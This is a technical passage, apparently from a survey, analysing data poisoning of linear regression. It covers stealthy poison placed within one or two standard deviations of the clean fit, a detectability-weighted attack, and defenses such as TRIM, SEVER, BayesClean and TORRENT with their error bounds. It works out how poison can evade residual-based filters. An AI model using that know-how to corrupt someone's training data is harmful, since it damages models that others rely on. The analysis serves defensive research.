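starts include, with probability at least $1-\delta$, one whose trimmed loss is within a constant factor of the minimum. For six parameters, 80% of the points and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this is about 11,000 starts, compared with the 38 needed just to find a clean subset. The constant depends on how well the kept points determine the parameters and on how much leverage the most distant ones have.

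They also give an algorithm, Adaptive-LTS, that does not depend on a lucky starting point. The user sets limits on the slopes, and the algorithm finds a fit whose trimmed loss is guaranteed to be close to the best within those limits, though the fit may cover slightly fewer points. Its slopes can still be far from correct, because very different lines can have almost the same trimmed loss. No search method can help when the attacker's line has the lowest trimmed loss, as it did in the earlier example of a rare category.

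## Poison placed close to the clean data

TRIM discards the points with the largest residuals, so an attacker can evade it by keeping the residuals of poisoned points no larger than those of clean points. Each poisoned point then does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them to have the same effect.

### Two standard deviations off the line

This example uses the earlier model with one feature, equal to 1 or −1, and no constant. The clean responses now have normally distributed noise around the true line, with standard deviation 0.1. The attacker controls 20% of a large training set and puts every false response 0.2 from the line, above it where $x=1$ and below it where $x=-1$.

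The slope shifts by $\varepsilon r=0.2\times0.2=0.04$. This adds $0.04^2=0.0016$ to the MSE, which is 16% of the noise variance of 0.01. The attacker could get the same shift by falsifying 5% of the records by 0.8 each, but those records would lie eight standard deviations out.

A false record two standard deviations from the true line doesn't look odd on its own, because about 5% of the clean records lie at least that far away. Once the fit has shifted, the false records have residuals of 0.16, and 14% of the clean records have larger ones. Most of these are on the opposite side of the fitted line from the poison, because the fit has moved away from them.

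TRIM makes the damage worse here, even when given the exact share of false records, 20%. It starts from a fit to all the data and discards the clean records with residuals above 0.16, which make up 11% of the training set. To reach 20%, it also discards a little under half of the false records. Losing so many clean records from the side opposite the poison moves the fit slightly further toward the poison. After about ten rounds, all the false records are back in the fit and the slope is off by 0.078. The added error is then 61% of the noise variance.

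TRIM's error bound still holds. At this poisoning rate it covers only three quarters of the clean records, and TRIM has dropped the rest.

The outcome depends on how far out the poison lies. The table gives the added error as a percentage of the noise variance, still with 20% poison:

| Distance from the true line | No defense | TRIM discards 20% | TRIM discards 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4% | 19% | 49% |
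| 2 standard deviations | 16% | 61% | About 0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 36% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 5 standard deviations | 100% | About 0 | About 0 |

An attacker trying to do the most damage to an undefended model would choose the last row and achieve nothing against TRIM. Discarding more records than necessary protects the model against poison at two standard deviations. But if the poison is only one standard deviation out, the extra trimming removes still more of the clean records that were limiting the poison's effect on the fitted line.

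### Detecting the poison as a group

A defender who knows how noisy the clean data should be could test whether the variance of all the residuals is too high. In the example, poison at two standard deviations raises this variance by 44%, which would be easy to notice in a large dataset. Poison at one standard deviation lowers it by 4%, so the test would not detect the poison.

Russo (2023), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied such tests for least-squares models that predict a system's next state from its current state and a control input. If the attacker's changes are independent of the noise, they cannot lower the expected sum of squared residuals and will generally raise it. An attacker who has seen the data can avoid this increase, and Russo designed an attack that distorts the fit and still passes standard residual tests.

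Ordinary-looking values can also do a lot of harm. In one of Russo's examples, the attacker replaces the recorded control inputs with new random draws from the same distribution. No test of the inputs alone can distinguish them from the originals, but the estimated effect of the inputs falls toward zero as the dataset grows. The defender can catch this attack by testing whether the inputs help predict the next state. With 1,000 samples, the test statistic was about 233 on the original data and 0.15 on the poisoned data.

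### The stealth attack

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published an attack on regression that weighs damage against the risk of detection. Their reasoning is that a defender who discovers poison may throw away the whole training set, in which case even a very damaging attack achieves nothing. The attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p}\;\tau\,W(\theta^\star)-(1-\tau)\,R(D_p),$$

where $W$ is the poisoned model's error on clean validation data and $R$ is the detectability risk. The effectiveness weight $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\tau=1$ only damage counts, and lower values favor points that are harder to detect.

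To define the risk, the attacker fits the clean data and computes the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the residuals. Shifting the clean line up and down by $\sigma$ gives two bands. The risk is the loss of the false records measured from the upper band, multiplied by their loss measured from the lower one. For a single record with residual $r$ from the clean line, this equals

$$R=\tfrac12(r-\sigma)^2\cdot\tfrac12(r+\sigma)^2=\tfrac14\,(r^2-\sigma^2)^2.$$

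The risk is zero at $r=\pm\sigma$, $\sigma^4/4$ on the clean line and $16\sigma^4$ at three standard deviations. A simpler penalty, such as the squared residual from the clean line, would be lowest on the line itself, where a record has no pull on the fit. The product instead rewards records that are slightly off the line. (The paper describes the term as penalizing points near the bands, but by its own formula the penalty on a single point vanishes there.)

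The attack optimizes records in batches, and each of the two losses is an average over the batch. The risk is therefore zero only if the whole batch lies on the same band, upper or lower. A batch split evenly between the bands has a risk of $\sigma^4$, four times that of a batch on the clean line. This favors batches that pull the entire line up or down over batches that tilt it by lying above it at one end and below it at the other. A defender doesn't care whether the poison is all on one side, so the formula may rule out some attacks that would be just as hard to detect.

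### Why the two objectives need normalizing

Damage is in squared units of the response, and risk is in those units to the fourth power. Multiplying all the responses by 10 therefore multiplies the damage by 100 and the risk by 10,000, so the same $\tau$ would produce a much more cautious attack.

In a synthetic example without normalization, the false records were extreme outliers at $\tau=1$ and already sat among the clean data at $\tau=0.6$. Lower values changed little, because the risk term dominated. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues fix this in two steps:

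1. They run the attack with $\tau=1$, record the risk of each batch, and divide all later risks by the largest of these values.
2. Before optimizing each new batch, they divide the damage by the validation error that the earlier batches have already caused.

The second divisor only roughly estimates the maximum damage, which depends on the earlier batches. In the synthetic example, the estimate was good enough that the records moved gradually from outliers to inliers as $\tau$ fell.

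### How they tested it

Their attacker knows the training data but not the defense, so they computed the attack once against an undefended model, by reverse-mode differentiation, and tested the same false records against every defense. The four datasets were:

| Dataset | Training records | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
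| Energy use of household appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

Each batch replaced 7.5% of the training records, up to a total of 45%, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data. The first comparison covered TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER. SEVER, introduced in 2019, computes the gradient of the loss at each record and discards records whose gradients stand out. In linear regression, that gradient is the residual times the features, so a false record with an ordinary residual and ordinary features does not stand out.

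Carnerero-Cano and colleagues score a defense by its gain, the percentage by which it lowers test error relative to the undefended poisoned model. A negative gain means the defense raised the error. In the example above, TRIM with the correct number would have a gain of about −39% against poison at two standard deviations.

### What stealth costs the attacker

On all four datasets, the undefended model's error was highest at $\tau=1$ and fell as $\tau$ decreased to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The paper shows these errors only as curves.

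In the extreme case of $\tau=0$, the attacker cares only about the risk, and every false record ends up one standard deviation from the clean line. By the earlier bound $\alpha r^2/4$, these records raise an OLS model's error on the clean training data by at most 6% at a poisoning rate of 20%, and by at most 20% at a rate of 45%. With $\tau=0.1$, the records may lie further out and do more harm. The $\tau=0$ limit still qualifies the paper's conclusion that stealthy attacks cause significant errors, because a defense can have a large negative gain on a model that the poison alone barely damaged.

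### How the existing defenses did

At $\tau=1$, when the attacker did not try to hide the poison, some defenses helped only at poisoning rates below about 15% and did harm above that. At $\tau=0.1$, most defenses had a negative gain. Huber regression did badly at every value of $\tau$ on every dataset except the appliance data. This is unsurprising for stealthy poison, because its residuals can stay below Huber's threshold.

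Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also attacked neural networks with two hidden layers on the loan and heart data. The undefended networks had larger errors than the linear models, and most defenses did not protect the networks adequately either.

The failure at $\tau=1$ needs a different explanation, because those records are not hidden. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that enough poison pulls the fit so far that the clean records have larger errors than the poison. *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024) defines a model's "poisonability" as the number of false records at which the clean and false records have equal average errors. In the earlier example of a captured fit, if TRIM starts from a fit to all the data, it keeps all the poison once the number of false records exceeds this value.

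For the noisy example with $x=\pm1$, the average squared errors are equal at a poisoning rate of

$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{r^2}\right).$$

The average errors of the poison and the clean data are equal at 48% poison when the poison is placed at five standard deviations, and at 37.5% when it is placed at two. At one standard deviation the threshold is zero, so any amount of poison has average errors no larger than the clean data's. But TRIM failed at 20% with poison at two standard deviations, well below the 37.5% threshold. A defense can fail before the averages meet if a tail of clean records has larger residuals than the poison.

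The defenses' settings also affected these results. TRIM and SEVER always discarded 40% of the records, whatever the true poisoning rate. At a rate of 7.5%, they discarded at least 35% of the clean records. At 45%, at least one in twelve of the remaining records was poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose 40% because they were testing rates up to 45%, but this choice makes it hard to separate whether trimming can detect stealthy poison from how much harm comes from trimming too much.

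### BayesClean

Their own defense, BayesClean, does not need an assumed poisoning rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best value. For a record with features $x$, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1\beta+x^\top\Sigma\,x.$$

The first term is the noise variance, which the method estimates from the training data. The second reflects uncertainty about the weights, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma$. BayesClean accepts records whose responses lie close enough to $\mu$, measured in units of $\sigma_*$, and fits the final model to them. Poison that doesn't follow the clean pattern raises the noise estimate, which widens the accepted interval. The number of rejected records therefore depends on the data.

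The printed rule accepts a record if $|y|\le|\mu+0.5\,\sigma_*|$. This must be a misprint, because with $\mu=-1$ and $\sigma_*=1$ it would reject a record that exactly matches its prediction. The text describes an interval around the mean, which would be $|y-\mu|\le0.5\,\sigma_*$.

BayesClean accepts only records within 0.5 standard deviations, which is a very narrow interval. It flags records between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations for inspection, but in the experiments it rejected those too. If the data are clean and the noise is normal, this discards 62% of the records, compared with 40% for the other defenses. BayesClean doesn't assume a poisoning rate, but the 0.5 cutoff makes it a very aggressive filter.

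Model uncertainty also affects BayesClean less than the name suggests. With a weak prior, $x^\top\Sigma x$ is roughly the noise variance times the record's leverage. Average leverage is the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of records, which is below 3% for the loan data. BayesClean therefore applies a single cutoff on residual size to most records. High leverage widens the interval, which makes a high-leverage false record harder to reject.

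In the $x=\pm1$ example with 20% poison, BayesClean rejects all the false records at one, two and five standard deviations. But it also rejects the clean records farthest from the shifted line, so part of the shift remains. The added error falls from 4% to 3% of the noise variance at one standard deviation, from 16% to 13% at two, and from 100% to 46% at five. TRIM, given the correct number of clean records, does far better at five standard deviations and much worse at one and two.

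### BayesClean compared with the other defenses

The second set of tests compared BayesClean with TRIM, SEVER, Proda and DUTI. DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items, 2018) searches for the training records that most affect the error on a small set of records known to be clean.

On linear regression, TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly did well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones. BayesClean's gain was steadier and sometimes grew with the amount of poison. It beat most of the other defenses at rates above 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. At low rates and $\tau=1$, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe it only as competitive, so a defender who expects a few obvious false records has little reason to prefer it.

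DUTI also did well, except on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted records, too few to determine a model with 13 features. It had 48 to 296 on the other datasets. A defender who can verify a few hundred records may not need BayesClean.

Proda was at a disadvantage throughout. It fitted its initial models to groups of five records, although every dataset had at least 13 features. Like TRIM and SEVER, it also discarded 40% of the records.

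All of the attacks were optimized against an undefended model, so the results show how BayesClean performs against an attacker who does not know about it. An attacker who did know could keep the poison inside the interval that BayesClean accepts. In the $x=\pm1$ example, 20% poison placed 0.0575 from the true line would add about 1% of the noise variance to an undefended model's error. BayesClean would accept all of this poison and reject 65% of the clean records, which would raise the added error to 9% of the noise variance.

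### Why TRIM looked nearly perfect in 2018

Jagielski and colleagues found that TRIM kept the MSE within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in nearly every case. Their experiments differ from those of 2026 in several ways at once:

| | Jagielski and colleagues | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Damage only | Damage and stealth, weighted by $\tau$ |
| Poisoning rate | 4% to 20% | Up to 45% |
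| Records TRIM discards | The exact number of false ones | Always 40% |
| False records | Added to the clean ones | Replace clean ones |
| Model | Ridge regression and LASSO | No penalty, 30 to 70 gradient steps |
| Benchmark for TRIM | Unpoisoned model | Undefended poisoned model |

The benchmarks matter when comparing the figures, because a defense can have a positive gain and still leave the error far above the unpoisoned model's.

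The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in so many ways. Stealth cannot explain the whole gap, because some defenses also failed at $\tau=1$ in the 2026 experiments. The higher poisoning rates and the fixed 40% probably also contribute.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned records in one synthetic example with a single feature, but never on the real datasets. In the synthetic example, TRIM removed the poison at a poisoning rate of 20% but began to miss some of it at about 24%, while BayesClean still filtered it out at 30%. Running the $\tau=0.3$ attack on the real datasets at rates up to 20%, with TRIM given the correct number, would separate the effects of stealth and overtrimming. The calculation for poison at one and two standard deviations suggests that TRIM would still fail if the poisoned records stayed that close to the clean fit.

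## Proved error bounds when corruption depends on the data

A theorem can cover every attack within a given budget, including poison hidden close to the clean fit, while experiments test a defense only against attacks that someone has tried. TRIM's 2018 bound covers all such attacks but limits the error on only some of the clean records. Stronger theorems limit the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones, which protects everyone's predictions, but they require assumptions about the features.

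### Trimming when only the responses are false

Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, proved an error bound for data-dependent corruption three years before TRIM. Their bound applies to a trimming loop called TORRENT. The attacker sees all $N$ records, the true weights and the noise, and can then change up to $\varepsilon N$ responses to any values, but not the features. TORRENT runs the same loop as TRIM with OLS, but starts from a fit to all the records. It drops $k$ records in each round, with $k$ at least $\varepsilon N$.

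The theorem requires every large subset of the records to determine the fit well. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the sum of $(v^\top x_i)^2$ over a set of records measures how much those records reveal about the slope in that direction. Let $\Lambda_k$ be the largest such sum over all directions and all sets of $k$ records, and let $\ell_{N-k}$ be the smallest over all directions and all sets of $N-k$ records. If the clean data have no noise and

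$$(1+\sqrt2)\,\Lambda_k<\ell_{N-k},$$

TORRENT converges to the true weights.

The proof follows the false errors that remain in the kept set. Let $E_t$ be the square root of their summed squares in round $t$, and let $q=\Lambda_k/\ell_{N-k}$. Refitting moves the weights off target by an amount proportional to $E_t$. Trimming then ensures that the kept records have a total squared residual no larger than that of an equally large set of clean records. Together these facts give

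$$E_{t+1}^2\le q^2E_t^2+2q\,E_tE_{t+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_{t+1}\le(1+\sqrt2)\,q\,E_t.$$

The remaining errors therefore shrink by at least a constant factor each round. The condition must hold for every subset because an attacker who has seen the features can falsify whichever responses do the most damage.

This condition rules out the earlier rare-category failure, where 80 records lay at the origin and 40 at $x=1$, and 20 of those 40 were false. With $k=20$, both $\Lambda_k$ and $\ell_{N-k}$ equal 20, so the condition fails. In this one-feature model, a category satisfies the condition only if it has more than 3.4 times as many records as the learner trims.

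The condition also excludes the example where 20 false points at $x=5$ determined the fit despite 80 clean points at $x=\pm1$. There, $\Lambda_k$ is 500 and $\ell_{N-k}$ is only 80. But the condition is stricter than necessary, because it also fails with 10 false points at $x=5$, where TRIM recovered the true slope.

For Gaussian features and enough data, Bhatia and colleagues state that TORRENT tolerates a corruption rate of up to 1/65, or about 1.5%. In their appendix, they prove only 1/190 and say that tighter inequalities would give 1/65. The 1/65 figure is plausible, since a direct calculation for unlimited Gaussian data shows that the condition holds for corruption rates up to about 5.4%. No method can tolerate 50%, because an attacker who controls half the responses can make them fit a different line exactly.

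In experiments, TORRENT recovered the weights with about 40% of the responses corrupted, but the corrupted records and values were chosen at random. *A Bayesian Robust Regression Method for Corrupted Data Reconstruction* (2022) reports that TORRENT does well when an attacker corrupts the responses of high-leverage points but poorly against an adaptive attack.

### An error that does not shrink with the poisoning rate

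Noise in the clean responses weakens the guarantee. Bhatia and colleagues prove that if this noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, TORRENT's weights end up within a constant multiple of $\sigma$ of the true weights. The constant in their proof is at least about 7 for features with unit variance. The proof also needs a stricter condition, $16\Lambda_k<\ell_{N-k}$, which for unlimited Gaussian data holds only up to a corruption rate of about 0.6%, so the 1/65 figure does not carry over to noisy data.

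A bound of order $\sigma$ is weak when $\varepsilon$ is small. With no false responses, OLS would converge to the true weights as the data grew, but the bound would still allow an error of several $\sigma$. The bound is this loose because the proof treats all the noise as adversarial.

Shen and Sanghavi proved a similar result for iterative trimmed loss minimization, which applies the same loop to any model with a loss function. For linear regression with false responses, they assume that large subsets determine the fit well, that the share of clean records exceeds an unspecified constant, and that the learner keeps fewer records than are clean. Each round then at least halves the distance to the true weights but adds an error proportional to $\sigma$, so the distance settles at a constant multiple of $\sigma$, even with infinite data. They also show that the method is inconsistent, so a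 better proof could reduce the leftover error but not eliminate it.

### A sharper analysis of trimming

*Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) proved that the leftover error shrinks almost in proportion to the poisoning rate. The method repeatedly refits the model to the records that are most likely under the current model. With Gaussian noise, the most likely records have the smallest squared residuals, so for linear regression this is trimmed least squares with two changes. The learner first discards the $\varepsilon N$ records with the largest responses in absolute value. It then trims another $\varepsilon N$ in each round, starting from zero weights.

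The theorem assumes that:

- the clean features have mean zero and thin tails, like those of a Gaussian distribution;
- the learner knows $\varepsilon$, which must be below an unspecified small constant;
- the number of records is at least of order $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features.

With high probability, the distance between the fitted and true weights is then at most of order

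$$\sigma\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Without the unknown constant, this is $0.046\sigma$ at a poisoning rate of 1% and $0.007\sigma$ at 0.1%.

The proof limits how hard the surviving false records can pull. Let $r_i$ be their residuals and $v$ the direction from the fitted weights to the true ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their combined pull is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac1N\sum r_i^2}\;\sqrt{\frac1N\sum(v^\top x_i)^2}.$$

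A false record survives trimming only if its residual is no larger than those of the clean records that the learner discarded. Once the fit is close, those residuals come mostly from the tail of the noise, so the first factor is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. The second factor is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ because the features are uncorrupted, and no $\varepsilon N$ records from a thin-tailed distribution can collectively lie very far from its center. Multiplying the two factors gives the bound.

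This is consistent with the earlier example in which TRIM made matters worse. There, 20% poison at two standard deviations left a slope error of 0.078 with $\sigma=0.1$, while $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is 0.032. The constant in the theorem could explain the difference, and the theorem may not apply at a poisoning rate as high as 20%.

Trimming does not have the best error rate for this problem. Awasthi and colleagues cite an earlier result in which Huber regression achieves a rate of $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ when the features are thin-tailed. An attacker who can change only the responses cannot create the high-leverage points that defeated Huber regression in 2018.

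### The error that no method can remove

Some error of order $\varepsilon\sigma$ remains whatever the method and however large the sample. Suppose there are two possible true lines, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of clean records under each. If the lines are close enough, the attacker can choose false records with distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ such that

$$(1-\varepsilon)P_1+\varepsilon Q_1=(1-\varepsilon)P_2+\varepsilon Q_2.$$

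In each case, the attacker adds the records that would be more common if the other line were true. The learner sees the same distribution either way, so in one of the two cases any estimate must be off by at least half the distance between the lines. The poisoned mixtures can match if the total variation distance between $P_1$ and $P_2$ (the largest difference between their probabilities for any event) is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. For Gaussian noise, the lines can then differ by an amount of order $\varepsilon\sigma$.

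In the example with $x=\pm1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and 20% poison, two slopes can be 0.064 apart and still produce identical data, so no method can guarantee a slope error below 0.032. An error of that size adds about 10% of the noise variance to the MSE. The attacker needs to know only the distribution the sample comes from, not the sample itself.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, found an exception. It applies when the features are true and Gaussian, and each response is false with the same probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of the features. The false values themselves may depend on the features. The best possible error is then of order

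$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac dN}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\log(N\varepsilon^2/d+e)}}\right),$$

which goes to zero as $N$ grows. An earlier published theorem had claimed a floor of order $\varepsilon\sigma$ for this setting, but its proof changed the distribution of the features.

The improvement comes from records far from the center. A given shift in the response at a distant $x$ requires only a small change in slope, so a learner who concentrates on distant records estimates the slope more accurately. The gain is slow, since with $\varepsilon=0.1$, increasing the number of records per feature from a thousand to a million only halves the second term. The method also has to search over all directions, which is infeasible with many features. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm that accesses the data only through approximate averages can do better than order $\varepsilon\sigma$.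 Most standard fitting methods access the data this way.

When an attacker chooses which responses to falsify, the error floor again applies to every method, because the attacker can concentrate the falsified records among the distant ones. The analysis of TORRENT assumes this kind of attacker. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues note that with true Gaussian features, ordinary robust regression already reaches the floor up to a logarithmic factor.

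### Why false features defeat residual trimming

In the proof for trimmed maximum likelihood, the second factor is small only because the features are uncorrupted. An attacker who controls both features and responses can make it large by adding false records with extreme feature values that lie close to a wrong regression line and so have small residuals from it. Such an attacker can also violate TORRENT's condition, because the false records count toward $\Lambda_k$.

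Awasthi and colleagues solve this by filtering the features first. The learner rescales them to have unit variance in every direction, removes or downweights records that make the spread too large in some direction, and then runs the trimming loop. The error is again of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. However, the learner must know the true covariance of the features, and an estimate from poisoned data may be wrong.

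### SEVER

SEVER, from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, looks at features and residuals together. It works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the current records.
2. Compute the gradient of each record's loss. For linear regression, this is $g_i=x_i(w^\top x_i-y_i)$.
3. Subtract the average gradient and find the direction $v$ in which the gradients vary most, using a singular value decomposition.
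4. Score each record by the square of its centered gradient along $v$.
5. If the scores are small enough overall, stop. Otherwise draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every record at or above it, and return to step 1.

SEVER removes each record with probability proportional to its score, so if the false records account for most of the total score, it removes more false records than clean ones on average. The printed stopping rule compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of the clean gradients' standard deviation, but the units match only if it compares the average score with the variance.

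At the captured fit, TRIM discarded clean points because the 20 false ones had smaller residuals. SEVER instead removes the false points first, because each has a gradient of 6.90 and a score of about 48, while each clean point has a gradient of −1.72 and a score of about 3.

The method cannot correct the fit for the rare category, which has 20 real and 20 false records. OLS gives a slope of zero, the false records score 1.00, and the real ones score 0.81 or 1.21. Without outside information, no method could reliably tell the real and false records apart.

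SEVER's bound holds because false records that shift the average gradient also increase the variance of the gradients. If the false records have an average gradient of $m$ in some direction, they add about $\varepsilon m^2$ to the variance in that direction. If SEVER stops because this variance looks normal, $m$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the normal spread. The false records therefore shift the overall average by $\varepsilon m$, which is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times that spread. Stealthy poison can stay within this limit, which helps explain how it got past SEVER in the 2026 experiments.

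For linear regression, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues prove that the fitted weights are within order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ of the true ones. The theorem assumes that the features have bounded fourth moments, which is a much weaker assumption than thin tails. The features must also vary enough in every direction, a condition that the paper's short version of the theorem omits. For a single 0-or-1 category, this means that its share of the clean records must be at least a constant times $\varepsilon$. The theorem also requires $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ records, up to a constant.

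### SEVER's experiments

The experiments used an attack designed to make ridge regression predict zero for everyone. Each of the $p$ false records has features $X^\top y/(ps)$ and response $-s$, where $s$ is a number the attacker chooses. Together they add $-X^\top y$ to the equation for the fit, which cancels the clean data's contribution of $X^\top y$. The attackers then varied the features and responses separately and added a little noise, to get past the defenses and do more damage.

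Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues tested SEVER on synthetic data with 500 features and on drug-discovery data with 3,084 training records and 410 features. Each defense that removes records ran for four rounds, removing half as many records per round as there were false records. With $\alpha=0.1$ on the drug data, the test MSE was 1.42 for SEVER and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the other methods, compared with 1.23 without poison. Removing the records with the largest losses worked poorly because false and clean records had similar losses. Most of the simpler defenses did worse than removing nothing because they mainly discarded clean records.

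Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues also tuned the attack against SEVER, and SEVER's error remained fairly small. This is a better test than most defenses in this field have had, but it covers only variations on one kind of attack. SEVER's advantage over the best alternative on the drug data was also modest, at 1.42 against 1.51.

### What newer algorithms achieve

The remaining difficulty is that the learner does not know the covariance of the features. If the features hardly vary in some direction, a small error in the gradient there can correspond to a large error in the weights. With about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ records, a learner can estimate the covariance well enough to correct for this. The 2018 paper *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* achieved an error of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ this way for Gaussian features, and a 2025 algorithm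 has the same error rate and sample size.

*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of records needed to about $d/\varepsilon^4$, but has a larger error. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the features over all directions. For Gaussian features, the algorithm runs in close to linear time when $\kappa$ is moderate, and its typical prediction error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}$ if $\varepsilon\kappa$ is below some constant. At a poisoning rate of 1% and $\kappa=25$, this expression equals $0.5\sigma$, about ten times $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if the unknown constants in the two bounds are equal.

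They also give evidence that this is close to the best an efficient algorithm can do. With $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ held fixed, efficient algorithms based on approximate averages need on the order of $d^2$ records to improve substantially on $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}$. When $\varepsilon\kappa$ is large, a second lower bound suggests that with too few records no efficient method can do much better than setting every weight to zero. Both proofs cover only restricted classes of algorithms, so they do not rule out a better method of another kind.

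The table compares the guarantees. All rates leave out constants, and the last row also leaves out logarithmic factors in the number of records.

| Method | What may be false | Features | Records | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORRENT | Responses | Thin tails | $d$ | $\sigma$ |
| Iterative trimmed loss minimization | Responses | Large subsets determine the fit | $d\log d$ | $\sigma$ |
| Trimmed maximum likelihood | Responses | Thin tails | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
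| Trimmed maximum likelihood with a feature filter | Both | Thin tails, known covariance | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| SEVER | Both | Bounded fourth moments | $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ |
| Adil and colleagues | Both | Gaussian, $\varepsilon\kappa$ small | $d/\varepsilon^4$ | $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}$ |

These guarantees are of little use for datasets like those in the 2018 experiments. The house data had 275 features and about 584 training records at a poisoning rate of 20%. With the constants set to 1, trimmed maximum likelihood would need about 6,900 records, the algorithm of Adil and colleagues about 170,000, and SEVER about 40 trillion. A rate of 20% is also far above what TORRENT's theorem allows. Many of the features are columns for rare categories, which the guarantees' conditions on the features exclude or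 penalize heavily.

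## What guarantees for oblivious noise mean against real poisoners

The error floor of order $\varepsilon\sigma$ disappears if the corruption is oblivious. With enough data, a learner can then recover the correct weights even when most responses are corrupted. But even attackers who know very little violate the independence condition behind these guarantees.

### What the theorems prove

The strongest result for a standard method concerns Huber regression and comes from d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*. Their main theorem fixes the errors first and then draws Gaussian features, so the errors can take any values but cannot depend on the features. A response counts as clean if its error is at most 1 in size. If the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, and $N$ is at least a constant times $d/(1-\varepsilon)^2$, the squared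 distance between the fitted and true weights is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{(1-\varepsilon)^2N}.$$

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Oblivious corruption therefore acts like a loss of data. When 90% of the responses are false, the learner needs about 100 times as many records as when none are.

A second version of the theorem allows features that are not Gaussian, but requires the errors to be independent of one another and symmetric about zero. The features must also be well spread, which means that no weighted combination of them has more than 90% of its length on a small group of records, of order $d/(1-\varepsilon)^2$ in size.

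Rare categories violate the second condition, because a one-hot column is zero outside its category. For the house data, with 275 features and 20% of the responses false, $d/(1-\varepsilon)^2$ is 430, and the training set had only about 584 records. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such data. d'Orsi and colleagues prove that some condition of this kind is necessary.

*Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* reaches a similar rate with a faster method that resembles TRIM. Instead of keeping a fixed number of records, it sorts the residuals into intervals by size and looks for the first interval that holds few records. It puts the cutoff there, with a small random adjustment for each record. For Gaussian features and thin-tailed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error is at most of order

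$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac dN},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The false share can approach 100% as the dataset grows. The user must know $\sigma$ and the error of the initial fit to within a constant factor, and the proof uses fresh records in every round.

The paper also shows why keeping a fixed number of points can fail. In its example, the true slope is 0, the single feature is Gaussian, and 80% of the responses have 1 added to them. TORRENT keeps the best-fitted 20%. If it starts at a slope of 1, its estimate falls to about 0.79 and stays there, however large the sample. Starting from OLS would avoid this failure in this case, because random errors leave the OLS slope close to 0.

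### The step that needs independence

The proof for Huber regression starts at the true weights and asks how hard the data pull the fit away from them. Let $z_i$ be the error in response $i$, and let $\psi(z_i)$ be the same error cut off at $\pm k$. The pull is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi(z_i)\,x_i.$$

If the errors are independent of the features, the terms point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so the expected squared length of their sum is at most $k^2d/N$. (d'Orsi and colleagues use $k=2$ and print $2d/N$ instead of $4d/N$ because they omit a square, but the constant does not affect the result.) The clean records counteract the sum's pull with a strength proportional to their share, $1-\varepsilon$, and dividing the pull by that strength gives the error rate.

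An attacker who sees the features can prevent the cancellation. To move the fit in a direction $v$, the attacker gives each error the same sign as $v^\top x_i$. If the false records are a random sample and the features are Gaussian, the pull along $v$ is about $0.8\,\varepsilon k$, which does not shrink as $N$ grows. Falsifying the records where $v^\top x_i$ is largest in absolute value increases the pull further.

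With 10,000 records, 10 features and $k=2$, oblivious errors produce a pull of at most about 0.06. Matching the signs on a random 10% of the records produces 0.16, and choosing the most distant 10% produces 0.41. With a million records, the first figure falls to 0.006 and the other two stay the same. This is the same $\sqrt p$ advantage as before, and capping the residuals does not remove it.

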